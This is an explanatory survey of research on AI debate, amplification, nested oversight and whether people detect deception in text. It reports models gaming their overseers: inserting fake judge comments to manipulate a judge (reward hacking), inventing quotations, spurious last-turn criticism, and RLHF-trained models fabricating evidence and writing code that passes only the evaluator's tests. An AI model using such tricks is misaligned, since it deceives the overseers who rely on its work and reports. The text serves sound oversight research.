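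Their design resembles a 2025 experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical views judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. As Carro and colleagues describe it, debate outperformed consultancy there too, and the human judges gained less but started with higher accuracy. On such topics, people lack facts and also hold views that a debate has to change. The experiment also gave some model judges personas with their own beliefs, and these judges were more accurate than either people or models without personas.

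### Model judges on the same debates

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the debaters, already answered most questions correctly without their arguments. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, though only the drop after consultancies was significant. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly under these conditions. All three small open models became less accurate, but the drop was significant for only one.

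When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief, debate tended to strengthen whichever it held. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may be weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the instructions told the models both to keep to the assigned view and to revise it if they read strong enough reasons.

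Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The judge models had probably read the relevant facts in training, so they learned little from the debate. Much of a debate about mirror life would be new to most people, even though nobody had hidden the information from them. If they are right, an experiment that hides no evidence can still resemble one that does when the judge knows little enough about the topic.

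Their debates are also simple in that the questions don't need many steps of reasoning and are hard only because the subject is unfamiliar. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### Juries

Random errors by a judge weaken the training signal, but systematic errors are more dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, argue that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

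Diversity among judges matters because majority voting can amplify a shared misconception. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If a shared misconception makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and a larger jury is right even less often. A debater who can choose the claims will look for ones about which most judges share a misconception.

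Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read debates into group answers. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. This was a new analysis of existing answers, so it is not independent evidence that debate works. Weighting by confidence makes sense because individual judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all individual judges.

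In one experiment, discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Discussion could make models less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. Without the consensus rule, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected itself only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but it did not improve panels of seven copies of the same model. The different models also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of diversity helped.

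These debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trying to find the jury's weak points, so the results describe how juries do on average. Voudouris and colleagues are more concerned with the worst claims that a debater could steer juries towards.

### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training puts much more pressure on the judge because a model rewarded whenever the judge approves will learn any trick that wins approval. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent prevents it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the ratings.

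One experiment used competition-style mathematics problems to train a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the baseline, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice and Bob can both reason privately before writing, but the judge sees only what they write.

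In the baseline, Alice learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that were written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of the solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete. As training went on, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and a model trained using the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point difference between Alice's peak and the baseline's matters less than the baseline's later decline, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to work that can't be checked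 automatically.

### Why the critic gets at most 150 words

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the length of Alice's solution.

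Tripling Bob's word limit brought no clear benefit, since training and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits. At 150 words he became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. Here a tight limit protected a judge with limited capacity, but it also means Bob can't always explain a subtle error clearly, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues believe that training by debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

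One set of instructions asked Bob to be honest by confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. He still learned the same adversarial habits as when he was told to attack, including quibbling about the wording of the problem, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent project with a similar design, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism. When the critic spoke last, it sometimes first said that the solution seemed correct, then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that project could already solve most of the problems it was given. They think this led the researchers to weaken it by restricting its private reasoning.

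Giving Alice a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, as Elasky and colleagues also found. It did help with a judge that Kenton and colleagues had weakened by preventing it from reasoning first and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge and no rebuttal, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them even though it had the solution. With a rebuttal, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge. The software that Khan and colleagues used to verify quotations would catch the invented ones without relying on the judge.

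In a final test, Kenton and colleagues trained only Bob, using the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They don't know whether he had trouble convincing the judge because its verdicts were too hard to change or because they were too erratic to learn from.

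## Recursive oversight through short messages

In a debate, both sides have usually read everything relevant to the question. Amplification splits the task among many people or copies of a model, and most of them see only a message that someone else wrote. Suppose Alice wants to know whether a hundred-page design for a heating system contains a dangerous fault. She gives ten helpers ten pages each and asks them to report anything dangerous. One helper reads that a valve is rated for 6 bar, and another reads that the pressure can reach 8 bar on cold mornings. Neither figure looks dangerous on its own, so neither helper mentions it, and Alice concludes that the design is safe.

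The helpers left out the two numbers because they couldn't tell that the numbers mattered without seeing each other's pages. Nobody lied, and the messages had plenty of room for both numbers. Alice could have asked for every pressure and every rating, but only if she already suspected that pressure was the problem.

### How errors multiply

Helpers also make ordinary mistakes. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the final answer needs all of them, it is right with probability $p^n$. Suppose a question splits into three subquestions, each of those into three more, and each of those into three again. Including the original question, that makes $1+3+9+27=40$ tasks. If people get each task right 99% of the time, the final answer is right with probability

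$$0.99^{40}\approx 0.67$$

At 95% per task, the figure is 13%.

Having three people do each task and taking the majority answer helps most when their errors are independent. A task then goes wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens about three times in 10,000, and the final answer is right 98.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the final answer is still right only 67% of the time. If one error in ten is shared by all three, it is right about 95% of the time, and most of the remaining failures come from the shared errors.

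If a message about a design leaves out a valve's rating, everyone who relies on that message will lack it, so adding more readers won't help. A further checker can catch the omission only by looking at the design itself.

Some conclusions also survive a few wrong parts, as the proofs about stable arguments require, and for those $p^n$ is too pessimistic.

### Overseers who read only short messages

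Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, makes a similar distinction in *Universality and security amplification*. If one copy of a person occasionally behaves badly by chance, the other copies can outvote it. But if a clever argument would persuade that person to sabotage the work, it would persuade every copy that saw it. Christiano calls such a message an attack, though a long chain of questions and answers could also produce one by accident.

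A high-bandwidth overseer gets between fifteen minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of the input as time allows, and sees the helpers' replies in full. Most people imagine amplification this way, and it could be tried today. However, each copy of the overseer is open to attack, and a compromised copy can spread the attack to others through its messages.

The low-bandwidth overseer is limited to a fixed, finite set of short messages, but it can still pass longer material to other copies of itself without looking at that material. For example, it might receive the question "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", where [a] stands for something it never sees, and ask another copy "when did [a] happen?" Because the set is finite, developers could in principle record the overseer's response to every message and replace the person with the resulting table.

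Christiano hopes that every question simple enough to be in the set is safe, and that people can split every harder question into simpler ones. To define "simple", he imagines asking a well-meaning person to produce questions at random by various methods. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that the person produces question $Q$, its complexity is

$$k(Q)=-\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

in bits. Half of the time, the person first thinks of some other question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is at least $1/32$ as likely to come up as all the questions that lead to it put together. It is therefore certain to be simpler than the original question if the original accounts for no more than $1/32$ of that total. In other words, someone who sees only the subquestion must not have a good chance of guessing where it came from,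 so the subquestion has to discard about $\log_2 32=5$ bits of information about the original. "When did [a] happen?" meets this condition because it could come from a question about the Depression, the Spanish flu or many other things.

So the overseer is safe only because each step discards information. Christiano doubts this definition of complexity is right and expects researchers to find a better one.

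### Between 27 and 100 bits

Christiano says he would feel fairly safe relying on $10^8$ such questions not to contain an attack, and fairly unsafe with $10^{30}$. He isn't sure where between these numbers attacks would start to appear. Picking one message out of $10^8$ equally likely ones takes 27 bits, and one out of $10^{30}$ takes 100 bits.

The lower figure is based on how many questions people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds during normal working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to produce $10^8$. Christiano suspects that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would. At those rates, the same ten people would need between about three weeks and five years. No team could test $10^{30}$ questions this way.

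Discussions of the idea have put this range at 10 to 38 words of typical English, but that assumes fewer than three bits per word. At one bit per character and six characters per word, the range is about 4 to 17 words. A 600-word debate carries about 36 times as much information as the upper end of the range, which Christiano already considers unsafe.

Word counts are only a rough guide, because his numbers measure how likely a question is to come up. Eight random letters take about 38 bits, while a common question of ten words may take fewer.

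A system can also go wrong without any single message being an attack. Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" with a rough description of the user's values, and another copy is asked which action is best according to that description. Each question is harmless alone, but together they make the system pursue the description's errors as well as the user's wishes. Whoever divides the task into questions has to know that this combination is dangerous, because the danger can't be detected from either question alone.

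### Knowledge that does not fit into short messages

People can use many skills only when they see the whole input. A translator may turn a French sentence into good English without being able to explain how, and the translation would be much worse if the work were split among people who each saw only a few words. The researcher Wei Dai used this example to object to amplification with low-bandwidth overseers. On this view, people would first have to work out explicit rules for every skill, and the system would learn those rules instead of learning from people how to reason.

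Christiano writes that after enough rounds of amplification, the system may not know French at all and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He thinks this loss could be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside information, including human experts. For him, the important question is whether enough copies of what he calls an "impoverished overseer" could together solve arbitrarily hard problems, given the necessary facts, and he leaves it open. If amplification works well, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will rest on a small core of explicit reasoning that people understand.

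Christiano's reply about images used the cat-or-dog game, in which a debater supports a claim about pointed ears with claims about lines, and supports those with claims about single pixels. After playing three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. Amplification could then work up the same tree of claims, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

This reply is weaker than it seems because the debater in the game has seen the whole photograph and knows which lines to mention. Copies that each see only a few pixels would have to find those lines among all the other edges in the image. The game shows that short messages can justify the right answer once someone knows it, but in amplification, the copies also have to find it.

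Critics raised a related objection about science, that a researcher might spend a week absorbing everything known about a problem and then have no time left before handing over to a successor, who would have to start reading again. Christiano answered that anything people can write down formally can be divided among many workers, and that intuition is mainly a shortcut. He agreed that nobody had shown this to work for science as a whole.

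Some researchers who otherwise favour amplification doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer could compete with ordinary AI systems. Christiano's answer on speed is fairly convincing. Developers train a model to imitate what the tree of copies would produce and never run the whole tree, so the model can be fast even if the tree would be slow. But the model can't be expected to have skills that the tree lost, so a developer who wants a good translation will use another system.

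### Arguments judged one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step of it. Even its most restricted judges read far more than a low-bandwidth overseer would. In experiments from 2019, a judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 650 bits, and could question an honest expert and a malicious one about a music review. Each question went to another judge under the same limit, who chose between the two experts' answers.

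The 2020 experiment used 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported it with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert attacked each step, using only quotations from the review. Participants saw a single step and estimated how likely the claim was to be true, given the support for it. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

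Without any argument, people guessed right on 20 of the 51 claims. Among the 49 claims with enough judgements, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true ones and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers picked the pass mark after seeing the results, and accuracy fell below 60% at two other settings they reported, so 69% is probably too favourable.

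The low acceptance rate for true claims is what we would expect if errors compound across steps. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and if each sound step independently had an 81% chance of passing, a true claim would pass about 42% of the time. With 40 steps, it would almost never pass. Accuracy could rise with larger trees, as Ought hoped, only if the smaller steps were also much easier to judge. The data don't show whether the trees with subclaims did better than simpler ones that supported the claim directly with quotations.

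Using several judges per step helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Their estimates for the same step varied widely, but they also tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average probability above 50%. Averaging reduces the variation but doesn't remove this shared tendency. Ought got its best result by letting roughly the most sceptical judge decide each step, which helps explain why so many true claims failed.

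Ought then looked at individual errors, using a more lenient pass mark that let nine false claims through. In eight of those cases, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks spread over the review showed that the activists were older, but the second expert couldn't fit those remarks into a 200-character quotation. A typical review had about 5,000 characters. The message limit caused this error, and in some other cases about 300 characters would have been enough.

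More room would not have helped with another claim, that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims, that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, were correct. But they did not establish that he was excited about the politics, and in fact he admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap by quoting the review, because no passage in it addressed whether the claim followed from the subclaims. Letting the expert write one sentence of explanation might have fixed this, but Ought had not tested it.

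True claims failed for a different reason. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film seem avant-garde without using the word. No single sentence is strong evidence, so a judge who sees only a few short quotations misses the overall effect. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the method's 12 rejections of true claims under the lenient pass mark. Wei Dai's translator has the same difficulty because the meaning depends on the whole passage, which would not fit in a message.

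### Solving a problem by relay

A relay tests whether people can pass on unfinished work. For example, one programming puzzle is to find the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. One programmer might solve it alone in five hours. In a relay, each programmer would work for ten minutes and then hand over to the next. Thirty people would have the same five hours between them, but everyone after the first would have to spend part of their ten minutes understanding what the others had done.

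Groups in one such experiment struggled with their math problems. Someone who had watched them commented under *Solving math problems by relay* that the problems, the teams or the software might have been the cause, and that they could conclude little about the larger question. The commenter did learn something about the software and strategy such work needs.

Researchers would not have learned much about amplification from a failure, because its supporters never expected a few dozen people to solve hard problems this way without further tricks. They planned on much larger trees, with models doing much of the problem-splitting and reusing earlier answers. That makes their hypothesis hard to test, because affordable experiments are too small to refute it.

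### Models that each hold part of the evidence

Experiments with language models can separate the reasons for failure more cleanly, because researchers can record every message and calculate what an ideal reader would have concluded. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) does this with cooperative models. It distinguishes between failures that occur because the type of message can't carry the needed information, because the sender picks the wrong facts, and because the reader uses the facts incorrectly.

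In one of their examples, Alice knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and Bob knows which one the shop delivered. If each reports the probability that the order is correct, both say 50% whatever they have seen. These reports are accurate but contain no information about the answer. If Alice and Bob named the connectors instead, they would know whether the order was correct. The helpers who read about the valve and the pressure were in the same position.

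Chu and Shen measure the loss as the difference in remaining uncertainty. Leaving aside what everyone already knows, it is

$$\Delta=H(Y\mid P)-H(Y\mid U)$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $P$ the probabilities that the senders report and $U$ all the evidence they hold. $H$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for an ideal reader. With the connectors, $\Delta$ is one bit, which is the entire question.

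Reporting probabilities loses no information about the answer if each sender's evidence bears on it separately. Suppose three people inspect a machine with instruments that are right 70% of the time, and all three have also read an earlier inspection that makes a fault three times as likely as not. If every instrument indicates a fault, each person reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the earlier inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds, about 38 to 1. In the experiments, this correction recovered the exact probability in every case for two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

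On a fuller version of the connector task, in which the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature, combining the reported probabilities gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases. A reader who received the specifications themselves was right in all 60. The two Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so the whole loss came from sending probabilities instead of specifications. An overseer who asks helpers how worried they are will lose information in the same way, even if every helper is honest and well calibrated.

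### Asking before answering

In another task, Bob holds a table of yes-or-no entries and Alice knows which one she needs. If Bob has to write first, he must send the whole table, which takes 64 bits for 64 entries. If Alice names the entry first, her question takes 6 bits and his answer takes one. With 1,024 entries, sending the table takes 1,024 bits, while the question and answer together take 11.

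Chu and Shen allowed 64 tokens for the messages (a token is usually a word or part of one). When the models asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. When the table was sent first, one labelled entry at a time, both answered 74 correctly. The main strength of amplification is that the helper learns from the overseer's question what to look for, but this doesn't help an overseer who doesn't yet know what to ask.

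A more compact notation removed the difference. Written as a string of hexadecimal digits, the tables of up to 64 entries fitted into 64 tokens, and the larger model answered every question correctly without asking first. A table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, even though it had received every entry. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning, so the errors came from too little reasoning rather than from the message limit.

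A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left Alice's question out of the first message in 32 of 50 exchanges, so the copy holding the table had no basis for choosing what to send. The model got 35 answers right after these exchanges, compared with 37 when the table was sent first.

These tasks are artificial, and the messages were mostly facts that software copied word for word, so nothing was distorted. Freer conversation can lose far more information. Chu and Shen cite results from HiddenBench, a set of tasks that divide the evidence among a group of models. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single model with all the evidence was right 80.7%. Groups of people have a similar weakness, since they tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows.

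### What models put in their messages

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) examined what models write to each other when they all see the same problem. They ran five kinds of group, each with three copies of one model, on 4,133 problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The copies discussed each problem for up to three rounds. GPT-4o labelled each sentence as an answer, a step of reasoning, a check of earlier reasoning, a reference to another copy's message, or a statement that the answer had not changed.

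Most messages contained reasoning, but checks were rare unless the group's design called for them. In debates, 30% to 44% of messages contained a check. In groups where every copy revised its answer after reading the others, fewer than 10% did, and often fewer than 1%. Because copies in these groups rarely check what they read, adding more copies may not bring the benefit calculated for independent checks.

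The researchers then deleted one kind of sentence at a time from the messages and measured the effect on accuracy. They conclude that removing reasoning and checks significantly harms performance, but their figures are mixed. For one model, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy in mathematics by 19 points in one type of group and raised it by 18 in another. Averaged across the five types of group, removing the reasoning changed that model's accuracy by about one point in each subject. Deleting answers raised accuracy in mathematics by 17 points in one type of group, perhaps because the copies no longer adopted each other's early mistakes. Deleting checks raised accuracy in coding by 23 points in a debate.

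Chun and Ahmed also tried requiring every message to contain reasoning and a check, and to refer to any earlier messages. Copies that left something out had to revise, up to three times. This fixed up to 86% of the cases in which deleting sentences had turned a right answer into a wrong one, but on average only 4% to 30% of the problems that the group had got wrong from the start, depending on the model and the subject. Chun and Ahmed applied the method only to known failures, so nobody knows how many right answers it would have spoiled. Some of the failures would probably have been corrected on any second attempt.

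### Chains of overseers

Recursion can also apply to the overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Adding levels narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it supervises, but it also adds more points where oversight can fail.

Suppose a developer needs to cover a gap of 400 Elo points, which means that the stronger side would win about 91% of games between them. The following success rates are invented to show the trade-off:

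| Levels | Gap at each level | Success at each level | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 200 | 70% | 49% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 92% | 51% |

Four levels are best here, and adding more makes the result worse. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* derives the best number of levels for several oversight games. Even with that number, the chance of success in its numerical examples is below 52% when the system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and lower for larger gaps.

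As with the 40 tasks, these chances would improve if someone outside the chain could catch a failure at one level before it reached the next.

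## Whether people can detect deception from text

Someone reading an AI system's messages can't see a face, hear a voice or tell where the writer hesitated. Researchers call this reduced cues. In experiments with human liars, people who can see and hear the speaker detect lies hardly better than chance, even though many people believe that liars give themselves away by how they look and sound. The lack of these cues may therefore not be the main reason judges miss lies in text.

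### Accuracy with and without a face and voice

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements by strangers, half of them lies and each just under a minute long. The judges had no special training and no way to look anything up. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. At that accuracy, a verdict provides about 0.005 bits of information about whether the speaker lied.

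| What the judges had | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 53.0% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% |

Bond and DePaulo give no separate percentage for written transcripts, but they combined experiments that presented statements in different forms. Readers of transcripts were more accurate than people who watched silent video, and did not differ significantly from people who heard the speaker, with or without a picture. The comparison with silent video rests on only ten results, so the evidence on transcripts is thinner than the rest. Even so, using a transcript can't reduce a judge's accuracy much, because judges with picture and sound are only four percentage points better than chance.

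Seeing a speaker can also mislead judges. On silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to seem honest, but only 47% of those who strongly wanted to be believed. Wanting to be believed made speakers look dishonest whether or not they were lying, but it did not affect how truthful they sounded.

Accuracy varies little between studies. Police officers, judges and other professionals did no better than other people when both groups judged the same statements.

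### Why behaviour reveals so little

Judges might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because few reliable signs exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, set out to test both explanations. People do have doubtful ideas about lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. But correcting these ideas would help judges only if liars behaved differently from honest people, and mostly they don't. Researchers who reviewed 158 possible cues found that most had no connection with lying and the others generally had only a weak one.

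Bond and DePaulo suggest this is because people imagine a liar as tormented by guilt and the fear of exposure, when most liars find their own lies easy to justify and so have little torment to hide. An honest person who is afraid of not being believed may fit the stereotype better.

### The tendency to believe

Judges in these experiments called about 56% of statements true, although usually only half were. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as a hidden motive, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) add that this assumption usually serves people well, because a few prolific liars tell most lies.

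Suppose Alice reads 100 statements, ten of them lies. If she judges them at the average rates, she will call about 40 of them lies and be right about only five of those. Overall, she will be right 60% of the time. If she believed everything, she would be right 90% of the time, but she would miss all ten lies, which may be the only statements that matter to an overseer. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this theory in mind, and examines the effects of the experimenters' usual practice of using equal numbers of lies and truths.

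When two debaters argue for opposite answers, the judge can't believe both, but comparing how honest they seem would not help much. In Bond and DePaulo's data, true statements seem more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If apparent honesty is normally distributed, a judge who picks the more honest-looking of one truth and one lie will be right about 57% of the time. Human judges of debates about stories hidden from them were right 84% to 88% of the time, so they must have relied mainly on what the debaters said and quoted.

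### Facts, context and questions

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, people who describe how they discovered a lie usually say it took days, weeks or months, and that they learned the truth from physical evidence or another person. Most experiments exclude both sources. A debate can supply similar information within minutes, because the opponent may know the truth and a verified quotation can serve as evidence.

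Context helps a little. Judges who had already seen or heard a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not. Lies the speaker had no time to prepare were also slightly easier to detect.

Conversation alone makes no clear difference to how well people detect lies. People who spoke with the liar were no more accurate than onlookers, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard. Questions work better when the questioner plans them around something the liar doesn't know, a technique interviewers call the strategic use of evidence. Suppose Alice has a photograph of Bob's car outside the office on Sunday. If she shows it to him first, he can say he went in to collect his coat. If she first asks where he spent the day and he says he was at home, the photograph contradicts his answer. Barnes and colleagues used the same principle when they let a debater question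 a copy of the opponent that didn't know what the next attack would be.

Other methods examine the statement itself, for instance by checking how much detail it contains. Loconte and colleagues report that people can reach around 70% accuracy with such methods or with planned questions. A verdict at 70% accuracy provides about 0.12 bits of information, roughly 25 times as much as one at 54%. Even so, many researchers consider 70% too low for decisions in which a mistake could seriously harm someone.

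Text can also contain information that readers fail to use. In an earlier experiment described by Loconte and colleagues, people read transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Ordinary readers were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%, but a program trained on examples reached 77.3% on the same kind of transcript. The message limit can't explain that gap, because the human readers had the words too. But such programs often do worse on topics they weren't trained on, so the result doesn't mean that a general lie detector for text exists.

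### When a program makes the accusation

If software detects deception in transcripts better than people do, a judge could consult it. Loconte and colleagues tested how people use such advice. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious lie-detection program. The experimenters made the verdicts right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for another, and told each group its figure.

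The score for both people and programs is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People who saw the accurate program's verdicts scored 0.76, while the program alone scored 0.90, so they would have done better by copying it. With the inaccurate program, people scored 0.57 and the program 0.54, but the difference was not significant.

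Participants disagreed with the program most when it accused someone of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved its accusations an average of 19 points towards truthfulness, but moved its verdicts of truthfulness only 5 points the other way. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved from it, but disagreement did not grow with confidence for verdicts of truthfulness. Caution may explain part of this, because a person who always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one, but caution should affect both kinds of verdict equally.

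Participants who thought they were better than the program at detecting lies also departed further from its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may also have wanted to avoid the social cost of a false accusation. Whether people follow the advice may depend on how they get it. Loconte and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who chose to see a program's verdicts followed its accusations more often than people who saw the verdicts automatically.

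The fictitious program gave no reasons. A debater who accuses an opponent of lying can point to the false sentence, and the judge may be less reluctant to accept an accusation that the judge can check.

### From human liars to AI systems

An AI system has no body, so research on faces and gestures is not evidence of whether people could detect its lies. A synthetic voice would not make up for the missing cues, because the system or its designers would choose the tone as well as the words.

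Verbal signs of lying in people may not carry over to language models either. Some interview methods rely on the effort it takes a person to invent a story and keep it consistent. A language model can easily write a detailed account of something that never happened, so a lack of detail may be a poor sign that it is lying.

Experiments with human liars also test a narrower skill than overseeing an AI requires. In most of them, the speaker knows the truth and says something else. An overseer needs to know whether a model's answer is correct, and even a perfect detector of insincerity would miss the model's honest mistakes.

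Finally, the human liars were lying to strangers, and only about half of the experiments gave them time to prepare. Developers often train a model on many thousands of human ratings, which gives it far more practice at winning approval than any of these speakers had.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, without asking them to deceive anyone. People judged the models' work from before and after training. On reading questions from QuALITY, 35 evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run tests.

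Training hardly increased the share of correct answers, but people approved more of them:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
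| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They had access to the passage, but at an average reading speed they could read only about 700 words of it in three minutes. The trained model had learned to argue consistently, invent plausible evidence and select excerpts that seemed to support a wrong answer. Software that verifies quotations would have caught the invented evidence but not the selective quoting.

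The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed early in the evaluator's testing, though it passed 58% of the full set. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests because a pilot study showed that people usually write only a few simple ones. The programming result is therefore less surprising than the reading results, where the reward came from human ratings. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the trained model misled people far less often.

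They also tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and classifies its output. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model, but this one did little better than guessing on these models. The mistakes that training had made more persuasive may not have resembled lies in the model's internal activity.

### Rhetoric against an opponent

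Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard from only one side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can still sway a judge when an opponent replies. Language models wrote debates about four detective stories that the judges had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both were told not to invent facts.

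Liu and colleagues produced 68 debates. In 64 of them, they altered one side's arguments using anchoring, fallacies, jargon or verbosity. They altered the true accusation as often as the false one. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose a suspect.

The alterations moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The measure is

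$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,(p_A-p_B)$$

where $p_A$ is the share of judges who side with debater A when A's arguments are the altered ones, and $p_B$ is the share who side with A when B's are. If judges would otherwise split evenly, altering A's arguments gives A 58.6% of the verdicts, and altering B's leaves A with 41.4%. The shift is nearly as large as the ten points or so by which whole debates improved accuracy in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

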